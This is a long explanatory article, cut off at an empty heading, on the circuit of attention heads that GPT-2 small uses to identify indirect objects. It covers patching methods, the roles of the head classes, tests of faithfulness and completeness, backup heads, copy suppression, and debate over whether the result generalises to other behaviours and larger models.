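# Do language models run small, identifiable algorithms? The indirect object identification circuit and how far its result generalises

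## What the question asks and how it can be tested

GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, is a language model, a program that predicts how a text will continue. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". A simple rule gives the same answer: of the two names, choose the one that isn't the giver. But nobody wrote that rule into GPT-2 small. Training adjusted more than a hundred million numbers until the predictions improved, and nothing labels what each number does. The question is whether these numbers nevertheless implement a short procedure that produces "Mary", and whether anyone could find it and check that the model really uses it. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by their internal computations, exists largely to answer such questions.

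In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified a small algorithm that the model runs on this sentence and others like it. The algorithm finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one left over, and they attributed it to 26 components of the model. How far the result generalises is much less clear. Most detailed analyses of this kind still concern small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), and they are far from explaining reasoning or deception in the largest systems.

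### Four requirements

The claim that a model runs a small, identifiable algorithm combines four claims, and an explanation can satisfy some of them but not others. The explanation has to be small enough for a person to follow. Its parts need roles that can be described in words. Interventions on the model have to confirm that the parts have those roles. The parts also have to form an algorithm, meaning an ordered procedure in which later steps use the results of earlier ones.

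A model's algorithm can be fully understood in principle and still be too large for anyone to hold in their head. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied a simplified language model with a single layer. They rewrote its weights exactly, as tables showing how much each earlier word raises or lowers the score of each possible next word. Every entry has a plain meaning, but one such table can have about 2.5 billion entries. They compared the resulting understanding to that of someone who knows what it means to query a large database.

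Attempts to identify what a circuit does can fail even when the circuit is small. Software can now find the parts of a model that matter for a task with little human help, but people still do most of the work of explaining what those parts do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 84 small circuits with known answers and asked for the role of each of 163 components. The best agent chose the right category from five options for 79% of the components, but no agent scored above 0.59 out of 1 on written descriptions.

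The causal requirement can rule out explanations that look complete. A probe is a simple classifier that reads some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activity. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features, learned units that each stand for some property of the input. Removing features that ranked high for the probe but not for the model's own answer flipped 6% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing equally large sets that ranked high for both flipped up to 27%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in an image model trained to count objects, where some middle-layer activity affected the answer although a probe could barely read the count from it.

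Arithmetic is a case where a small, identifiable set of components does a task without running an algorithm. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, suffice for Meta's Llama3-8B to answer prompts such as "226 – 68 =". They could name a pattern for 91% of the most important neurons. One neuron, for instance, responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Many such rules of thumb apply at once, and their effects on the scores add up in no particular order, with nothing resembling borrowing or carrying. This is a procedure in a loose sense, but the distinction matters for prediction because a rule for subtraction would apply to numbers nobody has tried, including those that a collection of patterns would miss.

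The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets similar requirements for a mechanistic explanation, but no limit on size. The explanation must be localised, compositional, testable by interventions and predictive on new examples. The textbook adds that any such explanation is relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples, so an account of the Mary sentence at first applies only to GPT-2 small on sentences of that form.

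### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most language models since. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Each of the model's 12 layers computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. The final vector is therefore the sum of the original token's vector and the output of every component along the way. Much of the later work in this field depends on being able to take this sum apart term by term.

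Two sorts of component do the adding. An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one, and GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer. As Elhage and colleagues showed, a head does two separable things. To settle where it attends, it computes a "query" from the current position and a "key" from each position it can see, and the better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention that position gets. What it then copies depends on another pair of matrices, which the model applies to the vectors at the attended positions. In symbols, the output of a head at position i is

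Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and W_O W_V fixes what the head copies. A head may thus copy whatever name it attends to, while other heads, by writing into its query, determine which name that is.

An MLP layer, by contrast, works at one position at a time. It passes the vector through a large set of hidden units, called neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern and adds its own vector to the stream in proportion to how strongly it responds. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they were the part Elhage and colleagues had the least success understanding.

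At the last position, the model converts the final vector into a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. For the Mary sentence, the usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John" (e³ ≈ 20). In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer this measure because it is nearly linear in the residual stream, so each component's contribution adds to it. By contrast, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also cancels out the effect of any component that raises both names' logits equally, for instance because the next word is likely to be a name.

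### Removing and replacing parts

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. The result depends on the replacement. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, an arbitrary value that later components may never have received in training, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of texts. This removes information that varies across the set but keeps information that is constant, so the choice of set matters a good deal. For example, every sentence of the Mary type repeats a name, so an average over such sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated. Resampling ablation uses the same component's output on a different input.

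Activation patching generalises this last idea. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the model. In the clean run, the experimenter uses the original prompt and stores the components' outputs. The corrupted run uses a prompt altered so that the answer changes. The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's output with its stored output from the clean run.

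Suppose the corrupted prompt ends with "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" correct, and the component is a single attention head.

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 15.0 | 12.0 | +3.0 |
| Corrupted prompt | 12.0 | 15.0 | −3.0 |
| Corrupted prompt, head's clean output put in | 13.1 | 14.3 | −1.2 |
| Clean prompt, head's corrupted output put in | 14.7 | 12.3 | +2.4 |

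The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 6. Putting in the head's clean output recovers 1.8 of that gap, or 0.30 on a scale from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery). The last row shows the reverse experiment, in which the head accounts for only 0.6 of the 6, or 0.10.

The two numbers can differ because restoring a head's clean output tests whether that output is enough to bring the behaviour back, while inserting a corrupted output tests whether the behaviour needs the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. If either of two heads can do a job alone (an OR gate), corrupting one changes little because the other still works. If the job needs both (an AND gate), restoring only one has no effect. Real models contain both arrangements, so a small effect in one test is weak evidence that the head plays no part in the behaviour.

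Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both versions above call for a name, so a component that only signals "a name comes next" would score zero however much the model relied on it. The results depend on how the prompt is corrupted, too. Using the same sentences, Zhang and Nanda identified different sets of heads when they swapped a name than when they added random noise to it.

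Such scores may also not be fixed properties of a head. A head that contributes +0.5 might contribute a different amount if an earlier head had changed as well. Patching one component at a time generally cannot detect this, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) proved for idealised connections in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* In the simplest case, where one component's output depends linearly on another's and candidate mechanisms are limited to cubic polynomials, the method cannot detect differences along 30% of the dimensions of the candidate space for two components, or 71.4% for five. The remedy is to change both components at once. When Kadu and colleagues did this for two connected heads in the circuit for the Mary sentence, the later head's effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. Patching one head at a time therefore seems to have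 caused little error for that connection, though they regard the finding as exploratory because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

### What researchers knew before the 2022 result

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace efforts to look inside neural networks back to the 1980s. They describe 2016 to 2019 as the heyday of probing, which produced a rich catalogue of the information present in language models. However, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) erased such information from a model's activations and found that a property a probe detects accurately is not necessarily one the model uses for its predictions.

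The idea that one could read whole algorithms out of a network came from work on images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They found neurons that detect curves. The weights feeding those neurons were themselves arranged along a curve, so that they picked up short tangent pieces from simpler detectors in the previous layer. To check this account, the researchers set the weights by hand to match it and got detectors that behaved much like the originals. A larger circuit, spanning four layers, handled left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two mirrored pathways that suppressed each other, then merged them into neurons that respond to either. Some features were not as neatly separated. One layer had a clean car detector, but in the next layer the car feature was spread across neurons that mostly detected dogs.

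Olah and colleagues drew three claims from such cases, which they called speculative: that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect the features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. Later researchers usually call the last claim universality. Olah and colleagues described their evidence for it as anecdotal. Curve detectors and one other low-level feature appeared in four well-known image networks, which is weak evidence about high-level features and weaker evidence about the circuits joining them. They wrote that if universality held strongly, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and use it on every new model, but if it mostly failed, each important model would need its own study.

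Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to language in 2021, using transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. Their main discovery was the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a passage mentions "Mary Smith" and later repeats "Mary". A head in the first layer copies the identity of each token into the position after it, so the position of "Smith" carries the information that "Mary" came before. At the second "Mary", a head in the next layer attends to the position with that information and raises the logit of "Smith". The rule works whatever the two tokens are, even in repeated sequences of random tokens, so it counts as an algorithm in a way that the arithmetic neurons do not.

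To see whether larger models also work like this, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They found that induction heads appear at the same time as a sudden improvement in the use of earlier text. Switching the heads off in small models reduced that ability, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Stronger causal evidence came later in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), where zeroing the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences, though a model of 3 billion stayed somewhat above chance.

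This earlier work did not explain how a language model completes the Mary and John sentence. InceptionV1 has no attention heads, and the two-layer transformers were toy models built for study. Induction heads do occur in full-sized models, but they are only one mechanism and do not fully explain how a model gets from a sentence to an answer. On this sentence, the induction rule favours the wrong word, "the", because the final word, "to", appeared earlier in front of "the". A head that simply copied the most frequent name would also be wrong, since it would favour "John". To produce "Mary", a model with MLP layers that learned from ordinary text has to combine several operations. Wang and colleagues thought existing research covered either simple behaviours in small models or complicated behaviours in larger ones, the latter only in broad terms. They chose the Mary sentence because it was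 real language with a rule simple enough to look for.

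## The 2022 result: how GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang and colleagues needed a task narrow enough to state exactly. They called it indirect object identification (IOI). Each sentence introduces two people and then mentions one of them again, as the person who gives or says something. That person is the subject (S), and the model has to continue with the other one, the indirect object (IO). In the Mary sentence, IO is "Mary" and S is "John". S1 means the first "John" and S2 the second. Three steps are enough to find the answer:

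1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates in which two people work, commute or argue together and one then gives or says something to the other. They filled the gaps from 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects, all single tokens so that positions lined up across sentences. Each template had an ABBA version, where IO comes first (as in the Mary sentence), and a BABA version, where S comes first.

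Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave IO a higher logit than S 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, a difference that makes IO about 35 times as probable as S. IO's probability averaged only 49%, since many words other than a name can follow "gave a drink to". The circuit is meant to explain the logit difference and doesn't cover why the model predicts a name there.

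To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over a second set of sentences, which used the same templates but three unrelated names ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to"). Because no name is repeated, these sentences have no single right answer. In an earlier version of the work, the researchers averaged over the IOI sentences themselves, according to a companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*. That average preserved the information that a name was repeated, so ablating the heads that detect repetition seemed to have almost no effect.

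### Tracing the answer backwards

The search started at the output. At each stage Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that feed directly into the parts they had already identified. Ordinary activation patching can't isolate these, because changing one head's output also changes every later head that reads it, and the measured effect mixes all those routes together. They therefore introduced path patching, which changes what a head sends along one route and holds the others fixed. It takes four runs of the model:

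1. Run the three-name version of a sentence and store every head's output.
2. Do the same for the original IOI sentence.
3. Run the original again with one head, the sender, set to its output from the three-name version and every other head held at its original output. Record what now arrives at the receiver, which may be the final vector or an input to some later head.
4. Run the original once more with the recorded value put in at the receiver, and let everything after that point respond normally.

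If the logit difference falls, the direct route from sender to receiver contributed to the right answer. The researchers averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences. The MLP layers respond normally throughout, so a "direct" route can pass through them but not through another head. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalised the technique to hypotheses that involve any number of routes.

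Only a few heads had a large effect with the final vector as receiver, all of them in the last layers. Heads 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero), 9.9 and 10.0 raised the logit difference, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 lowered it. The three helpful heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on IO. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads copy the names they attend to, and called them name movers. Across 500 examples, the more a name mover attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

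A correlation on IOI sentences doesn't show that the heads copy names in general, so the researchers also computed a copy score from the weights. They took the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first MLP layer, and multiplied it by the matrices that determine what the head copies. This simulates a head that gives all its attention to that position. They converted the result to logits and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. It was in over 95% of 1,000 samples for each of the three name movers, compared with under 20% for an average head.

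Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Their copy score was 98% when the sign of the copying matrices was reversed, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers and speculated that they make the model less confident, since a confident wrong prediction incurs a high loss in training. Later research explained them more fully.

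### Why the name movers attend to "Mary"

A head that copies any name it attends to needs something to direct it to the right one, which could happen through its keys or its queries. The key at "Mary" is an unlikely source, because GPT-2 heads cannot attend to later tokens and no name has been repeated by that point in the sentence. The researchers therefore took the name movers' queries at the final token, "to", as the next receiver.

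Four heads stood out: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Replacing what all four send to the name movers' queries shifted the name movers' attention from IO towards S1. The four heads therefore normally steer the name movers' attention away from the subject, so Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads. At the final token, these heads place an average of 0.51 of their attention on S2, the second "John".

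There are two ways in which such a head could steer attention away from the first "John". It could pass on the name, so that the name movers avoid "John" wherever it stands. Or it could pass on a location, so that they avoid that position whatever name is there. Wang and colleagues called these the token signal and the position signal. To separate them, they ran the model on a normal IOI sentence but gave the S-inhibition heads the outputs they had produced on an altered one. Suppose the altered sentence has other names in the same arrangement, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". The position signal is then still correct, while the token signal is irrelevant. If the altered sentence begins "When John and Mary" and John is still the giver, the name is right but the position is that of "Mary" in the original. Making Mary the giver in the original sentence turns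 both signals against the right answer. Combining the changes gave six cases, with these logit differences:

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The six values are close to a simple sum,

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · S_pos + 0.99 · S_tok

where S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and S_tok is 1, 0 or −1 down the rows of the table. The mean error is about 7% of the baseline. Position thus counts for more than twice as much as the name. The bottom right value is the most striking, because there the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary", although the sentence it is reading still calls for "Mary". Four heads' outputs were enough to reverse the answer.

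A later exhaustive search likewise found that a few heads can change the model's answer. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small. For each subset, they replaced the heads' final-token outputs with those from a sentence with a different answer. Three heads were the fewest needed to make the model score the other sentence's answer above the original one in more than 90% of cases.

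It was less clear what the position signal encodes. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from sentences that had a longer opening but the same distance between the two occurrences of S, the logit difference barely changed (3.57 instead of 3.56). They concluded that the signal was probably relative, a pointer from S2 back to S1, but said they had little evidence for this. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) later suggested that the signal encodes whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". On BABA sentences, where it appeared before, the S-inhibition heads seem to work partly by steering attention towards the other name, so their label describes only some of what they do.

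### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads attend to S2, not S1, yet they pass on the location of S1. Some earlier head must therefore have written that location into the residual stream at S2. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four heads with a clear effect, which obtain the location in different ways.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from S2 back to S1. On sequences of random tokens, they are among the three heads in the model that attend most strongly to an earlier copy of the current token. Wang and colleagues called them duplicate token heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to the token just after S1, which in the Mary sentence is "went". Induction heads behave this way, and both heads passed the usual tests for induction on repeated random sequences. Wang and colleagues traced their keys back to two earlier heads they rely on, 2.2 and 4.11,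 which have the highest scores in the model for attending to the previous token.

To check that the duplicate token and induction heads supply the position signal, the researchers replaced their outputs with those from sentences in which the position was altered. The logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by altering the S-inhibition heads directly. When the replacement outputs came from sentences with a different name for S in the same position, it fell by less than 8% of that drop. The name must therefore reach the S-inhibition heads some other way, presumably from S2, which they attend to.

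The circuit includes three more heads that act through the S-inhibition heads' keys, and their behaviour is less distinct. Head 0.10 attends from S2 to S1 but also attends a good deal to the tokens between them, and it doesn't stand out on random sequences. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 resemble induction heads, though 5.8 gives less than 0.1 of its attention to "went". Wang and colleagues labelled all three "fuzzy" versions of the clearer types and suspected that they amplify the position signal.

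The evidence for these early heads is weaker than the evidence for the name movers. The researchers didn't have time to check whether the duplicate token heads' weights detect matching tokens, or whether those heads copy position information. They also didn't explain how an induction head, which usually predicts that "went" will follow the second "John" if it followed the first, writes a pointer instead.

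The model processes the Mary sentence in the following order. At "went", the previous token heads write that the token before it was "John". At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and the induction heads attend to "went", and both groups write the position of the first "John". At "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy this position and the name. This changes the name movers' queries so that they match "Mary" better than the first "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit, and the negative name movers undo part of this increase.

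| Class | Heads | Position where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after S1 | Copy the identity of S1 one place forward |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | Attend to S1 and write its location |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | Attend to the token after S1 and write the location of S1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final token | Attend to S2 and steer the name movers away from S1 |
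| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final token | Attend to IO and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final token | Attend to IO and lower its logit |

The circuit matches the three-step rule less closely than it first appears. The early heads detect a repetition, the middle heads use it to mark a position to avoid, and the last heads copy a name from a different position. No group of heads lists the names and removes one. The procedure still counts as an algorithm because later steps use the results of earlier ones.

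### Heads that took over

Every class in the table has more than one member, so the researchers wondered whether they had missed any heads. When they removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads do most of the copying.

Path patching on the damaged model showed that heads that had contributed little before were now raising the logit difference. The negative name movers were lowering it less, and one of them, 10.7, had begun to raise it. Wang and colleagues selected eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a threshold they admitted was arbitrary, and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resembled ordinary name movers, while 10.2 and 11.9 attended equally to both names and copied both, 11.2 favoured S1, and 9.7 attended to S2 and lowered its logit.

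They thought the most likely cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a recorded conversation with three of the researchers, one participant raised an early doubt, reporting signs of weaker compensation in GPT-Neo, a model of the same size that its developers are thought to have trained without dropout. Later studies found such self-repair well beyond this task.

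A researcher who judged heads by removing them would therefore have concluded that the name movers barely matter, although they do most of the copying in the intact model. The eight backups bring the circuit to 26 heads, 18% of the model's 144. Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1% because they count each head separately at each token position, and most of the circuit's heads matter to their account at only one position.

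### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Because of the backup heads, the researchers wanted a more systematic check that they had found the right heads. They wrote F(M) for the full model's mean logit difference and F(C) for the circuit's, measured with every head outside the circuit set to its three-name average. The MLP layers kept running in both cases, so "the circuit alone" means the 26 heads plus all 12 MLP layers.

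Faithfulness measures how close the two numbers are. The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Alexandre Variengien, one of the researchers, later ran a stricter check in which he replaced the activity outside the circuit with activity from other, randomly chosen sentences and also restricted the routes between the heads inside the circuit. About 50% of the logit difference remained, and 22% when he also limited the MLP layers. He thought the explanation was worse than he had believed from the 87% figure, though not so bad as to put the main claims in serious doubt.

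High faithfulness can coexist with a large omission. Imagine a model with two identical circuits side by side, either of which can produce the right answer alone. An explanation that described only the first would reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly. The omission shows up only if someone removes the first circuit from both the explanation and the model, since the explanation then has nothing left while the model carries on with its second circuit. The completeness test generalises this. For every subset K of the circuit's heads, removing K from both should leave them about equal, so that

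|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

stays small. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, far too many to try. Removing random subsets gave small gaps, and so did removing whole classes of heads. Then the researchers searched for trouble on purpose, adding heads to K one at a time to widen the gap, and reached gaps of up to 3.09. That is nearly as large as the entire logit difference of the intact model. The sets they found make no obvious sense. One consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and nobody could say why that combination should matter. The circuit thus describes the intact model fairly well, but for some kinds of damage it is a poor guide to what the model will do.

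The minimality test checks for the opposite fault, including heads that do nothing. A head passes if removing it changes the logit difference once some set of other heads has been removed. The backup heads need such a test because they matter only after the name movers are gone. All 26 heads passed, with effects of at least 1% of the original logit difference, but the effects vary widely. Once the other two duplicate token heads are removed, removing head 0.1 lowers the difference from 1.90 to 0.60. For backup head 9.0, the best available test gives a drop from 0.45 to 0.41. Changes in either direction count, so name mover 9.6 passes even though removing it after the other two name movers raised the difference from 1.91 to 2.11, the reverse of what its role would suggest.

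Wang and colleagues then compared their circuit with a naive one of 13 heads, which left out the backups, the negative name movers and the three fuzzy heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, much better than the larger circuit's 0.46. One possible reason is that its omissions cancel out, since negative name movers lower the logit difference and backups raise it. But the naive circuit failed the completeness test on random subsets and whole classes, where the larger one had done well, so ranking the two by faithfulness alone would have favoured the less complete circuit. Under the deliberate search, both did about equally badly.

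All three tests concern which heads belong in the circuit and don't show that a head does what its name suggests. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws a related distinction between behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's. For the IOI circuit, the evidence on intermediate steps comes from the copy scores, the attention patterns and the experiments with altered signals. This evidence is strongest for heads near the output and weaker for earlier ones.

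### A failure the circuit predicts

If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the right answer as well should cause errors. The researchers tested this by inserting a short sentence about IO, such as "Mary had a good day", after the two people are introduced and before one gives something to the other. The mean logit difference dropped to 1.23, and the model gave S a higher logit than IO 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences. When the inserted sentence repeated S instead, so that "John" occurred three times, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

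This is a real prediction about behaviour, and knowing the circuit let one of the researchers find it with an hour's thought. But Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found such examples without the circuit by trying enough sentences. The three-step rule also only partly explains the result. Taken literally, it drops both names and leaves nothing to output, so it gives no reason to expect the model to still prefer the right name in more than three quarters of cases. Wang and colleagues observed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and said they didn't fully understand what followed. Other researchers later tested many more variations of the prompt.

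### What remained unexplained

The most obvious gap is the MLP layers, which the researchers left running in all their main experiments. In a separate check, removing the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference. Removing any other one alone did little, but removing all of the others together brought the difference down to −1.1. These layers therefore do something the task needs that the account doesn't specify. A comment on *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* suggests, with medium confidence, that the first MLP layer in GPT-2 mainly helps to encode which token is at each position, in which case almost any task would fail without it.

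A second gap is in the middle of the circuit. The S-inhibition heads matter because they attend to S2, but Wang and colleagues couldn't explain what causes this attention pattern. When they looked for its origin, they found many components that each contributed a little. Path patching is much less useful in such cases than when a few heads stand out, as the name movers did.

The account also describes average behaviour. Across individual sentences, the logit difference had a standard deviation of about 40% of its mean, which the researchers could not explain well. In replies to readers of *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, they suggested that the circuit might differ somewhat between templates and interact with meaning. For example, if Elizabeth decides to give a bone, "a dog" is a reasonable continuation, but if she decides to give a kiss, a person's name is more likely.

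Finally, they took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family. There, too, only a small set of heads affected the output directly. But some of those heads attended to neither IO nor S, so their role was more complicated than copying a name.

### From one success to a general claim

Wang and colleagues presented the circuit as evidence that a mechanistic understanding of large models is feasible. Written out, the argument is a proof of concept:

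1. GPT-2 small learned from ordinary text, and nobody designed it to be easy to explain.
2. One of its behaviours depends mostly on 26 heads, whose roles people can describe and interventions largely support.
3. So at least one behaviour of one real language model decomposes into a small, identifiable algorithm.

A single case is enough to show that something is possible, and this one is good enough for that purpose. The failed completeness search weakens the argument only to a limited extent, since the second step is qualified with "mostly". The case rules out the view that training always produces a model in which no part has a describable job, which was a reasonable fear about a model of this kind in 2022.

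The claim that language models typically work this way is much stronger, and needs further premises:

4. Other behaviours are about as orderly as IOI.
5. A single circuit covers a behaviour across the range of sentences people actually write.
6. Other models, including far larger ones, work in ways that are no harder to describe.
7. The algorithms that networks learn are within human understanding, and the work of finding them stays affordable.

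The researchers themselves gave reasons to doubt that IOI is representative. In their companion post they call their approach "streetlight interpretability", after the habit of searching where the light is good. They had picked the task largely because it looked like an algorithm from the outside, and such tasks are more likely to have discrete steps inside. They suspected that most behaviours of language models consist of huge numbers of small correlations spread over many components. Success on a task chosen for its tractability is little evidence about the tasks they passed over. The evidence on the next two premises was also weak. The unexplained variation between sentences counts somewhat against a single circuit for every prompt, and GPT-2 medium already looked different from GPT-2 small.

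The last premise is more philosophical. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call its first half the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true. A single success can illustrate the conjecture but can't establish it. How quickly the effort of explaining networks grows is a separate question. One participant in the discussion of the *Walkthrough* wanted to see the work per example shrink as researchers explained more examples, and feared that each new behaviour might be an unrelated problem.

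In the same exchange, both sides accepted that the evidence so far fitted two hypotheses equally well. One was that the approach would scale up to detecting deception in future models, and the other was that it would work on easy problems and fail completely on hard ones. Success on the Mary sentence is expected under both, so it doesn't favour either. It is evidence only against a third hypothesis, that the approach doesn't work at all. One participant thought nobody should have been surprised that it works at all, because neuroscientists had long ago worked out circuits such as the one toads use to detect prey.

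Wang and colleagues expected a more modest kind of generality, which they explained by comparing their study to biologists' work on model organisms. Biologists study one species in great detail because some of what they find holds for many others, even though the species differ in most details. Wang and colleagues expected the same of the phenomena they had found, such as heads that compensate for missing ones, heads that push against the right answer, and heads that pass on a location instead of a word. They already had early signs that heads that push against the right answer appear on other tasks. This kind of generality doesn't require the 26 heads, or anything like them, to recur in another model, but it also gives less support to the idea that small, identifiable algorithms are the normal way language models work.

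## Corrections to the GPT-2 small account, from 2023

Wang and colleagues labelled the heads in their circuit by what they do on a single type of sentence. Such sentences are rare in ordinary text, so a label could be accurate for IOI and still misleading about what the head does in general. From 2023, researchers re-examined the same model to check the labels and to find out why removing the name movers reduces performance so little. Some also analysed the heads' outputs to test whether the circuit passes along a name and a position.

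### Head 10.7 on ordinary text

The negative name movers were the oddest heads in the 2022 circuit because they work against the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. It found that the head mostly does what the paper calls copy suppression. When earlier components predict a token that is already in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. For example, given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

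"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" checks the last two steps, attention and suppression, in the head's weights. For the attention step, it gives the head a query representing the prediction of one token and compares that query with the keys of every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best match was the predicted token itself. For the suppression step, it calculates how the head would change every logit if it attended to only one token. In 84.70% of cases, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

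To find out how much of the head's behaviour this covers, they stripped the head down to copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of those only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They then compared this reduced head with no head at all:

share explained = 1 − D(reduced head) / D(head removed)

D is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions move from the originals. The share was 76.9%, but it depends a good deal on the measure. By the absolute change in the model's loss on each token, copy suppression explains only 45%, partly because KL divergence barely changes when the probability of a very improbable correct token changes. Many other late heads also kept more than half of their effect under the same treatment, though none kept as much as head 10.7. Copy suppression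 is probably the head's main function, but a sizeable part of its behaviour is still unexplained, including how strongly it acts in a given context.

On the Mary sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", and the negative heads attend to "Mary" because of that prediction. When McDougall and colleagues replaced what the name movers send to the negative heads with output from three-name sentences, both negative heads attended about equally to the two names. Head 10.7 does lower the right name's logit on this task, as observed in 2022, but the label was too narrow because it was based on this task alone. The head suppresses names here because the model is about to copy them, and elsewhere it suppresses "Adobe" or "Beijing" in the same way. It also suppresses the continuation of a repeated random sequence, which contains no names, more than any other head in the model.

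Wang and colleagues had guessed that these heads make the model less confident. This has some support, since removing the direct effect of head 10.7 takes the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. But McDougall and colleagues thought this might be a side effect of suppressing naive copying, and they left open why such heads form.

### How the model compensates for missing heads

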